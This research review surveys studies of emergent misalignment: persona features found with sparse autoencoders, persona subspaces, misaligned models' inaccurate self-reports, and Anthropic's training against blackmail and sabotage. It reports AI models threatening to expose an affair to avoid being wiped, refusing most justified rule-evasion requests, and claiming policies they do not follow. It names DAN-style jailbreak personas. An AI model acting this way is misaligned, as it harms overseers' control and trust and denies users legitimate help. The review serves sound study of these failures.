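Wang and colleagues searched for whatever had changed in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice or insecure code, without choosing a trait in advance as a difference of averages requires. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's activations down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained the autoencoder on pretraining text because they suspected that the concepts that guide generalisation form during pretraining.

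They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 44 questions and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They added each feature to the original GPT-4o to see which would make it misbehave, and subtracted each from the misaligned models to see which would stop the misbehaviour. They limited the strength of these changes so that at most 10 per cent of the answers became incoherent. From these tests, they identified the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

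The most powerful of the ten is active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona feature. When they added it to the original GPT-4o, 57 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, in the style of a comically evil character. Several of the other features concern sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Among the models they examined, the increase in the toxic persona feature alone separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

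Their explanation, which is close to the one Evans gave for insecure code, is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model has already learned, so the model also shows that character's other behaviours.

The toxic persona explains only part of the misbehaviour. Adding it made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts 54 per cent of the time but never made it get facts wrong, whereas the models trained on wrong advice did both. Adding a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors 22 per cent of the time. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. These models therefore seem to have acquired a blend of several kinds of disreputable speaker rather than a single persona, in proportions that depend on the training data.

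The feature can also reveal a change before behaviour does. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, it was already substantially more active, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. It was also more active than usual in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but also scored zero for misalignment. So a model that shows no misalignment on the standard questions may still have moved some way towards a bad character.

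### Removing a persona before it takes hold

Steering shows that a direction can cause misbehaviour, but not that fine-tuning depends on that direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests both claims with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model first wrote a response under neutral instructions. Nadaf then had it process that response twice, once with an introduction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an introduction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations over its words reflected how the speaker had been described.

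Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and kept the four strongest directions in each, which together form a subspace. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces for different areas overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. A difference in writing style alone might have produced this overlap, so Nadaf extracted subspaces for style in the same way. About 82 per cent of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

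Nadaf fixed the subspace before training any misaligned model with it. Nadaf projected it out of the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice in one experiment, and added it to the original model without fine-tuning in another.

| Experiment | Broad misalignment (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7 |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0 |
| The same, with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5 |
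| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at five increasing strengths | 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8, 45.4 |
| No fine-tuning, random vector added at the same strengths | No misalignment |

The random controls make this stronger evidence than steering alone, because without them any similar disturbance might have explained the change. When Nadaf instead fine-tuned the model normally and removed the subspace only while it was answering, misalignment fell by just 36 per cent. After training, the behaviour evidently no longer depended on that subspace alone, although removing it then may be a weaker intervention.

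Nadaf had required in advance that the model still learn the narrow task almost as well as before, but the intervention lowered its score for giving the trained kind of bad advice from 0.902 to 0.000. Part of this drop follows from the scoring, which used the same alignment ratings for the narrow task as for the broad one. But the intervention may also have prevented the model from representing a bad adviser at all. If so, the result is less surprising than it first sounds, because it shows that a model can't become a generally bad character when it can't represent bad characters.

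Another result casts doubt on how well this model reproduces the original phenomenon. Nadaf trained it separately on insecure code and on the same code requested for a lesson. At the first training step, the insecure version pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the lesson version did, with a difference of about 7 per cent of the push they shared. But ordinary harmless chat pushed it more than either. After training, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned with the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent with the lesson version, so the clear contrast seen in GPT-4o was absent or even reversed.

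"Pre-existing" also means only that the subspace existed before the bad advice. Nadaf took it from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so it did not necessarily come from pretraining. The method of removal matters too. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which subtracting a persona direction during fine-tuning, instead of projecting it out, raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. According to them, subtraction pushes the activations past zero, as in the two-number example, and training then compensates.

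A structure shared across subjects may help explain why models learn the broad lesson. Nadaf compared three published models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, respectively. All three had shifted in nearly the same direction (0.90 on a scale where matched random changes scored 0.11). Soligo and colleagues had also found that misaligned models converge on similar representations. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, later work by the same group suggests that training can produce broad misalignment more easily than a failure confined to one subject.

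A solution could be easier because it is more efficient, meaning that it fits the examples with a smaller change to the network. It could also be more stable, meaning that small disturbances or further training are less likely to dislodge it. Either property would give the model an inductive bias towards the broad lesson. The network already has a direction for giving bad advice in general, but it may have to learn something new to give bad advice only about medicine.

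### Damage to the model's other characters

All this assumes that fine-tuning moves the assistant towards a different character but leaves the model's ability to portray characters intact. In *Persona-Model Collapse*, Costa and Vicente propose that this ability deteriorates. They asked models to play 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and to answer a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times in each role. The models rated statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" from 0 to 5.

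After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's answers became more extreme. It gave a rating of 0 or 5 in 73 per cent of cases, up from 19 per cent. Its ratings for each character also became less consistent. For 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and statement, the ratings differed by at least four points across ten repetitions, which had never happened before the training.

Much of this damage also occurred in models trained on secure code, which raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48 per cent. Across the four main models, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 60 per cent after training on secure code and 75 per cent after training on insecure code. The damage specific to harmful training was therefore the smaller part, but it appeared in every model and took a different form. Training on secure code usually moved an answer by one point, while training on insecure code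 more often moved it by two or more. General incompetence is an unlikely cause, since scores on a knowledge test did not fall detectably.

Costa and Vicente also examined the activations of Qwen3-235B, a larger Alibaba model, as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions the differences among the characters were spread over, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

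where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If the variation is spread equally over four directions, the ratio is 4, and if it all lies along one, the ratio is 1. Merely shifting every character towards evil by the same amount would leave it unchanged. In the last layer, the ratio was 10.5 per cent lower after insecure training than in the original model, and about 7 percentage points of that drop were specific to insecure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the specific drop was only about half a point, and it comes from a single training run for each kind of code.

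The questionnaire gives another reason to doubt that the models simply became a toxic character. When the original models played toxic characters on request, they rated care and fairness low. But most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated care and fairness high, along with nearly everything else.

Costa and Vicente think both changes can happen together, and the evidence supports that better than it supports collapse alone. Collapse, a general blurring of characters, would not explain why removing one particular subspace prevents misalignment when removing a random one doesn't. But it could explain why misaligned models are so erratic, which is hard to reconcile with a single well-defined persona.

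### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues state the persona account in its most general form. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and chatbot users mainly interact with it. They predict what a model will learn from a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

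As evidence, they cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction they call the Assistant Axis. The assistant lies at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human characters, and pushing a model toward the other extreme can make it stop identifying as an AI. The same axis exists in the corresponding pretrained models, before any assistant training. Marks and colleagues also report that features found in a pretrained model usually keep their meaning after later training.

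They acknowledge that behaviour extremely unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against the theory, and there are some possible examples. Chatbots have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself. Certain strings of near-gibberish make models comply with harmful requests, though no imaginable character would find them persuasive.

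Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to a network that portrays its character badly. Similarly, an author who thinks water boils at 50°C may write a knowledgeable character who says so, and the mistake reflects the author's limits. The dialogue would show that the author wasn't trying to write a character only if it served some other purpose, such as sending coded messages.

The reply is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could be explained as poor portrayal. Competent behaviour would be a better test. If a model skilfully pursued the same goal whichever character it was playing, poor portrayal could not explain it, and the goal would have to belong to something other than the characters. Marks and colleagues treat this possibility as open. Representations that develop only in later training and control behaviour would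 also count against the theory. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that some representations are new, and that current methods may be better at finding reused ones, which would make the evidence look more favourable to the theory than it is.

### From a direction to a value

The model's bad answers can't be explained by pure lookup, because the same few directions control its answers about crime, money and medicine. Removing one small subspace during training prevented all of the bad answers, which would be unlikely if the model had stored them separately.

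But a persona isn't yet a value. A value would lead a model to treat the stranger's gift card differently from the shop owner's questions about her own cameras. Steering pushes the activations the same way for every token, so the resulting character is wicked whatever the request. A direction that responded to differences between such cases would be much better evidence of a value, but none of these experiments tested for that.

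The experiments also mostly started from bad characters, so they don't show whether an ordinary assistant's good conduct depends on an equally compact representation. The Assistant Axis comes closest to answering this, but it seems to represent a professional manner as much as concern for others.

A retraining experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a model's general character can recover while a particular habit partly remains. They started with a version of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and gave misaligned answers 17.7 per cent of the time, then trained it on good examples for only 35 steps. Training on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1 per cent, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But the copy retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. This is roughly what we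 would expect if the original fine-tuning had taught the model both a persona and something closer to a rule.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* reports that teaching models to tell their own answers from those of other models reversed misalignment. The other kinds of retraining tested for comparison worked about as well, so the speed of the recovery does not show that any one kind is especially effective.

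These internal studies compare harmful with harmless training, so they don't show whether a moral rule changes a network differently from an arbitrary one. In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) tried to teach a tiny network the fictional rule of answering "neutral" whenever a prompt contained the made-up word "zentrium". None of the 12 training runs reached the required accuracy, and the pilot included no moral rule for comparison.

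With existing tools, researchers could extract persona directions from a model before fine-tuning, train grounded, arbitrary and inverted copies, and measure how far each copy moved along those directions. They could then repeat the training with the directions removed. If the grounded copy still learned its rule about shops but no longer declined gift-card misuse, extending the rule would have depended on the persona. If it still declined the misuse, something other than the persona would explain how it extended the rule.

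### What models report about themselves

After Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of o3-mini for wrong answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes included unprompted references to a "bad boy" persona, or to "AntiGPT" and "DAN", which are names from well-known prompts for getting around a chatbot's rules. The original model's reasoning more often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

Betley and other researchers had studied self-description more directly in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025). They fine-tuned models to follow a policy that the training data demonstrated but never stated, such as writing insecure code or making high-risk decisions. According to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), the models could afterwards describe the policy without seeing any examples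 of it.

A model that can describe its behaviour in general terms has learned more than separate answers, but the behaviour need not rest on a value. The models could also describe their preference for risk, which has no particular ethical reason behind it. A copy trained on the arbitrary shop rule might well report that it turns away shops whose names begin with B.

Vaugrante and colleagues then tested whether misaligned models recognise their broader change. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. They asked each model to rate itself in four ways: by choosing between two words such as "harmless" and "harmful", by giving a score in each of two formats, and by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. They also measured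 how harmful the model's answers actually were, counting the worst of ten answers to each question.

Models that behaved more harmfully tended to give themselves higher ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.79 across 15 models. The original models rated themselves close to 0. The average rating rose to 0.62 after fine-tuning on the wrong trivia and 0.36 after fine-tuning on the insecure code, and the trivia models were the more harmful of the two groups.

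The models' self-ratings matched their harmfulness less closely after retraining. For the trivia models, average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, less than half the way back to its original level of about 0.07. Their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14, more than four-fifths of the way back. Anyone relying on the self-ratings would have thought the models had mostly recovered. The gap was mainly in the two smaller versions, because the full-sized one returned almost to normal.

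Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a sharper mismatch in another model family. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets, then showed each model descriptions of an aligned AI system and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled more.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description (per cent of trials) | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts (per cent) |
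|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 96–100 | 87–93 |
| Insecure code | 0 | 65 |
| Bad security advice | 0 | 97 |
| Bad legal advice | 0 | 92 |

The models trained on security and legal advice were among the most harmful and never chose the misaligned description. Weckauff and colleagues found the same split when they showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99 per cent of the time when that answer was very harmful. The model trained on insecure code did so only 14 per cent of the time, but it picked its own harmless answers 97 per cent of the time.

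The form of the question affects how much the two studies disagree. Weckauff and colleagues also used the four-part self-rating, and the three models that called themselves aligned scored between 0.28 and 0.41 on it, well above the original model's 0.04. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code scored about the same as those three. A model can apparently rate itself as somewhat misaligned and still identify with the aligned system every time it has to choose. A researcher who used only one of these tests could therefore get a clear but wrong answer.

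### Insight or one more trained output

These reports could come from some access to the model's own states, or the model could be speaking as a character. A malicious character would plausibly describe itself as malicious, so a model playing one could give the right answer without examining its own states. Weckauff and colleagues think this is enough to explain the reports from models that described their behaviour correctly, but they note that it doesn't rule out real access.

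The models that called themselves aligned are harder to explain. If the persona account explained their denials by saying that a deceitful character would naturally deny being deceitful and disown its worst answers, it would fit both confession and denial, and the reports would not be evidence for or against it. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. Their preliminary look at the activations supports this. In every model, the direction associated with harmful behaviour was almost at right angles to the direction associated with self-rating, so either could change without much effect on the other.

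In other settings, there is some evidence that models have real access to facts about their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did this better than other models trained on the same data, and their predictions shifted when researchers changed their behaviour. A model relying only on the training data would not have had this advantage. However, the models had been trained for the task, and the paper leaves the limits of the ability in more complex situations to future work.

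When Weckauff and colleagues asked misaligned models to predict how harmful a judge would find their next answer, the models did poorly. They overestimated harm when the answer turned out harmless and underestimated it when it turned out harmful, which would also happen if they were guessing near the middle of the scale. Seeing the actual answer first improved the predictions only modestly, so some of the errors must come from poor judgement of harm rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

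The design of *Looking Inward* could separate the two explanations. Researchers could fine-tune a model on bad legal advice, then ask both that model and an unrelated one, trained on the same record of its answers, how the misaligned model would respond to new questions. If the unrelated model described it just as well, special self-knowledge would not be needed to explain the result. Until somebody runs this test, a self-report is best treated as one more behaviour to measure, and it needs checking against repeated samples of the model's behaviour. In Weckauff and colleagues' tests, every model looked considerably more harmful over ten attempts than over one.

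## Evidence from deployed models and their developers' training

Most of the experiments so far used copies that researchers had trained themselves, so they knew what each copy had learned from. The models people use have had far more training, and their developers keep most of the data secret. Anthropic does publish the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, in *Claude's Constitution*, but admits that Claude may not always live up to them. Training experiments that Anthropic has described and tests of finished models give better evidence of what a commercial model has learned.

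### Correct refusals, with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one test, an AI agent instructed to serve American interests reads emails revealing that an employee plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, threatened to expose the affair unless the employee cancelled the wipe.

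*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct misbehaviour in its Claude models. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across the three tests. Its pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the tests, so it couldn't have read about them.

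To reduce misalignment, the researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like those in the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not act unethically. Training on these transcripts lowered the misalignment rate only to 15 per cent, although every example showed the right behaviour.

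The researchers then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the assistant's system prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within society's rules. They deleted this instruction before training and again kept only the transcripts in which the assistant resisted. The new answers more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of passing over the unethical option. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

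| Training set for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (million tokens) | Misalignment on the three tests (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22 |
| Correct refusals in scenarios like the tests | 30 | 15 |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The two sets weren't matched controls, so the reasons may not explain the whole difference between 15 and 3 per cent. The plain refusals contained some reasons too. In a published sample, an AI that assesses damaged boats declines to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. Some of the added instructions also asked for different conduct, such as objecting openly to an unjust rule while leaving the decision to humans.

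The model probably also had less to learn from the plain refusals. It already tended to give these answers, so its loss on them was presumably low from the start and training would have changed the model little. Answers written under an instruction that the researchers later removed should have been less probable. The modest fall to 15 per cent is therefore poor evidence of lookup. If the model had learned to look up the right response, it should have done well on tests so close to its training.

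### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the tests lowered misalignment on those tests but didn't reduce it on a broader automated assessment that the training had not targeted. This is evidence that the learning was narrow.

The company saw something similar in its released models. It trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

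The researchers therefore looked for training data that didn't resemble the tests. In the set that worked best, the user has the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a user responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity wants automated defences to act more often without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and allowing quick action only where the effects are small and reversible.

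Sonnet 4 did about as well on the three tests after training on 3 million tokens of such conversations as it did after training on 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the tests. On an older version of the broad assessment, the copy trained on the conversations also showed less misaligned behaviour overall than the copies trained on either the smaller or the larger set of test-like scenarios.

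This is the clearest evidence from a developer that narrow and broad learning both occur. The researchers trained copies of the same model and tested them in situations similar to their training and in very different ones. Training on test-like scenarios mostly improved behaviour in similar scenarios, but the effects of training on advice about other people's problems carried over to situations where the model was an agent with tools and faced a problem itself. A list of responses to recognisable requests can't explain that transfer, though a value or a change of persona could.

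Conversations about ethical dilemmas were evidently not enough by themselves, and the quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of producing the data, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. When the researchers left this step out, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, not much better than with no such training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2 per cent.

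The advice was also closer to the tests than its format suggests. The model that planned the dataset started from a summary of the behaviour that worried Anthropic, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and chose principles relevant to it. The power-grid conversation, for example, is about how much an automated system should do without human approval, a question close to whether an AI should resist being shut down. The trained model still had to apply the principle to its own conduct.

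Sonnet 4.5 and the later models differ in many ways besides this training, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than comparing experimental copies. *AM-Bench* (2026), an outside set of tests for AI agents, found a difference in the same direction. Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and reasoned fully about the situation in 99.5 per cent of scenarios, compared with 85.4 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. The remaining cases include some in which the model behaved well but reasoned less completely.

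The original blackmail test is no longer very informative about new models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small replication of two of Anthropic's scenarios with four current models from three companies, none of which took the harmful action. It attributes this to developers having had time to train against such well-known scenarios, and calls for harder, less public ones. A perfect score could therefore come from broad learning or from training on scenarios close to the test, which worked poorly for Sonnet 4.5 outside those scenarios.

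Anthropic is also reporting on its own models, with tests and data that outsiders can't fully inspect. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models and that their tests cover a finite set of failures. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. This limit matters because, in the controlled comparison of reasons and bare rules, reasons gave little protection once training rewarded harm.

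### The name, the tools and the stories

Kutasov and colleagues also investigated why Claude 4 had misbehaved, and concluded that nothing in its training had encouraged blackmail. Nearly all its safety training was ordinary chat without tools, and in unfamiliar situations the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs, including those in science fiction.

This is similar to the grue-like rule about thieves, which gives different results once the model has tools. In a further experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the chat exercises. The tools were useless for the task and the users' requests stayed the same, but behaviour on the three tests improved noticeably faster during training. Some of what the model had learned was apparently tied to the chat format.

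Sonnet 4 also behaved considerably worse on a version of the sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Concern for the people affected shouldn't vary with the AI's name, but a persona easily could, because a model playing some other AI would draw on what it had read about other AIs.

The company therefore tried to change how the model predicts AIs in general will behave by training base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

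The comparison model skipped this stage, so the result doesn't show how large an effect an equal amount of text about something else would have had. Models that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less, which suggests that its content mattered. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This gap remained even in Opus 4.5, so a model can learn the character's opinions without fully adopting them.

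The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning in Anthropic's models, but that training included practice in responding safely to harmful requests, which reinforces what the documents taught. In OpenAI's similar experiment, the later training included no safety work, and little of the benefit remained. Neither result shows how well the benefit would survive training that opposes what the documents taught.

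### Refusing to help break bad rules

The developer's tests mostly measure whether a model behaves well when a reason applies. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested what deployed models do when the reason doesn't apply, as when the shop owner asked about her own cameras. There are usually good reasons not to help people get around rules, but they are much weaker when the rule is unjust or absurd, or comes from someone with no right to impose it.

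The dataset contains 1,290 requests, written by Gemini 3 Pro, from users who want to evade a rule. One user is a journalist under an authoritarian censor, and others face rules set by employers, landlords, schools and housing associations. In most cases, the rule is indefensible or unfairly applied, or the user has a compelling reason to break it. In the control cases, the rule is just. An automated check rejected cases where a reasonable person might defend a supposedly bad rule, and human reviewers approved 98 per cent of a sample of 200.

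The researchers put these requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. The models failed to help in 75.4 per cent of the cases where breaking the rule was justified. This figure includes long, sympathetic replies that suggested seeing a lawyer or filing a complaint but didn't provide what the user had asked for.

Some of these requests called for knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as how to break into computer systems. When the researchers excluded those requests, models still failed to help 59.6 per cent of the time.

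The quality of the rule had some effect on the models' responses. They helped 24.6 per cent of users with a justified case and only 4.2 per cent of those trying to evade a just rule. Without the potentially dangerous requests, the gap grew from about 20 points to 33. There should have been no gap if the models only recognised that someone was asking how to get around a rule, and a much larger one if they had a well-developed value.

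The models differed widely. The GPT-5.4 models helped with between 7.7 and 10.8 per cent of the justified requests, so their gap can't have been larger than 11 points. Grok 4 helped with 58.0 per cent, but also with 33.5 per cent of attempts to evade just rules. Its gap of 24.5 points was slightly larger than average, but helping so often with unjustified requests hardly shows good judgement. Claude and Gemini models distinguished the cases best.

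More than half of the refusals discussed whether the rule should be followed, and the models often recognised the problem with the rule but still declined to help. Human reviewers thought the automated judge was too quick to count responses as containing this discussion, so the true share is probably lower. GPT-5.4 assisted in about the same share of justified cases when allowed to reason before answering (9.7 per cent) as when it was not (9.9 per cent).

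Pattison and colleagues infer that something overrides the models' ability to reason about rules. That fits rule lookup, in which a model has one set of responses for discussing whether a rule is fair and another for requests to break one. But a cautious adviser could behave in much the same way. The model has only the user's account, can't check it, and may predict that a user who breaks an unjust rule will suffer for it. The judge classified about 70 per cent of the unhelpful replies as mentioning some harm other than breaking the rule itself, but the researchers think this figure is too high as well.

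### Stated policies and actual refusals

Another way to examine a deployed model is to ask for its rules and check whether it follows them. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models about 45 categories of potentially harmful request. Each model had to say when it refuses, when it complies and whether the wording of a request matters. A judge model then classified each stated policy, for example as an absolute refusal or as one with exceptions.

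Mittal compared these policies with 47,496 responses to test requests. The consistency score is the share of requests on which a model did what its stated policy predicted, averaged over the categories.

| Model | Categories with a claimed absolute refusal (of 45) | Consistency score | Refused harmful requests as first worded (per cent) | Refused altered versions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
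| o4-mini | 20 | 0.80 | 94 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0.55 | 67 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0.29 | 66 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0.25 | 56 | 19 |

All four models stated the same type of policy in only 5 of the 45 categories (11 per cent). Most inconsistencies were cases where a model had claimed to refuse absolutely and then complied.

Putting a request into dialect, misspelling it or translating it mostly leaves the harm unchanged, so the large drop in refusals after such rewording looks like strong evidence of lookup, though part of the drop may come from the scoring. A program first searched each answer for 48 refusal phrases and counted a substantial answer with none of them as compliance. Unless the list included phrases in other languages, a long refusal in Chinese would have counted as compliance.

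When a model acts against its stated policy, the fault is sometimes in the policy. DeepSeek-V3.1 claimed that it always refuses requests involving "religious proselytizing", then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Writing the post was reasonable, but a policy of always refusing such requests is strange. Mittal acknowledges that the questions may have pushed models towards stricter commitments than they would otherwise make. The questions also presented each topic as a matter for the model's safety policy, which may have made harmless topics sound forbidden.

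High consistency doesn't necessarily show good judgement either. The most consistent model, o4-mini, also refused every valid test item from a collection of requests that sound harmful but mostly aren't. Some of its refusals came from a filter run by the cloud provider, which Mittal counted as the model's own. o4-mini also wouldn't describe its policy in 13 categories, which the score excludes.

All four models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. The audit is more useful as evidence that a model's self-description needs checking against its behaviour, as the misaligned models that called themselves aligned also showed.

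### Cues left over from training data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how good training can produce rote responses. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. The requests in a dataset often share incidental features, such as a phrase or a format, and a model may learn to respond to those features. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, so the study is not fully independent.

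Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of rejecting correct sums, mentioned earlier, is one of their examples. They asked the model about 2 + 5 = 7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It wrongly answered no all 20 times to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The model could clearly do the sum, and the two questions mean the same thing, so the wording must have determined the answer.

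To find more such failures, the researchers built an automated search. One model writes requests with different combinations of features, another scores how badly the target model responds, and the search concentrates on the features that produce bad responses. They kept 75 results for each model and type of failure. When they searched for refusals of harmless requests, every result was a genuine failure for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, compared with 13 per cent for Gemini 3 and 1 per cent for Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused a routine programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, and warned that it was probably illegal.

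These percentages measure how easily a deliberate search finds failures, not how often users encounter them. Claude also failed much less often when given Anthropic's published system prompts. Anthropic trained the two smaller models, but not Opus 4.5, on scenarios close to its own tests. This may explain why their results differ from Opus 4.5's, but the difference could just as easily come from their size or other parts of their training.

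The researchers could only guess which data had caused a failure in a commercial model, but they could check their guesses with Tülu 3, whose developers have released all its training data. About 250 of the training examples correct a false belief about an invention, such as one in which the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 had learned to deny true claims in the same form, for example responding that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod.

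Murray and colleagues then trained new versions on different mixtures of data. Removing the false-invention examples reduced the wrongful denials, and so did adding questions about real inventions with straightforward answers. Every version still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false claims. The original examples fit both "correct false claims about inventions" and "deny claims about inventions", and the added examples ruled out the second.

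The model had apparently learned to treat the format as a cue to reject a claim and, to some extent, to be contrary in general. The false-invention examples belong to a larger set of about 11,000 that teach the model to question what users say. Leaving out that whole set made the model less likely to reject true claims in general.

The case closest to a moral rule involves the iPhone 13. Tülu 3's training data contained several refusals to reveal confidential technical details of that phone, and the trained model refused various harmless questions about it. Confidentiality is a sensible reason to refuse, but the model tied refusal to the product's name. Later reward training changed the strength of the learned cues that the researchers measured but did not generally remove them. Such cues also appeared in the largest version of Tülu 3, which has 405 billion parameters.

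### The missing arbitrary copy

Tülu 3 shows that some rigid behaviour comes from incidental cues, but it doesn't establish why a commercial model refuses to help the journalist evade the censor. The model might care about the harm that rule-breaking usually does and give it too much weight here. It might have no such concern and just react to requests for ways around a rule. Or it might be playing a timid official who avoids trouble. These observations fit 1a3orn's suspicion that many commercial refusals are rote, but they also fit the other explanations.

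A copy trained on just as many refusals, in the same style but with a reason unrelated to ethics, would help to distinguish them. If the copy was as rigid as the deployed model when its reason for refusing no longer applied, the rigidity would probably come from refusal training in general. If the deployed model adapted better, its moral training would have contributed something beyond practice in refusing.

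Outsiders can't run this comparison on Claude or GPT-5.4 because they don't have the training data or the model from before safety training. They could run it on Tülu 3, because the refusals in its training data are public. Researchers could replace the reasons given in those refusals, retrain the model from the same starting point, and test both versions on the requests from *Blind Refusal*.
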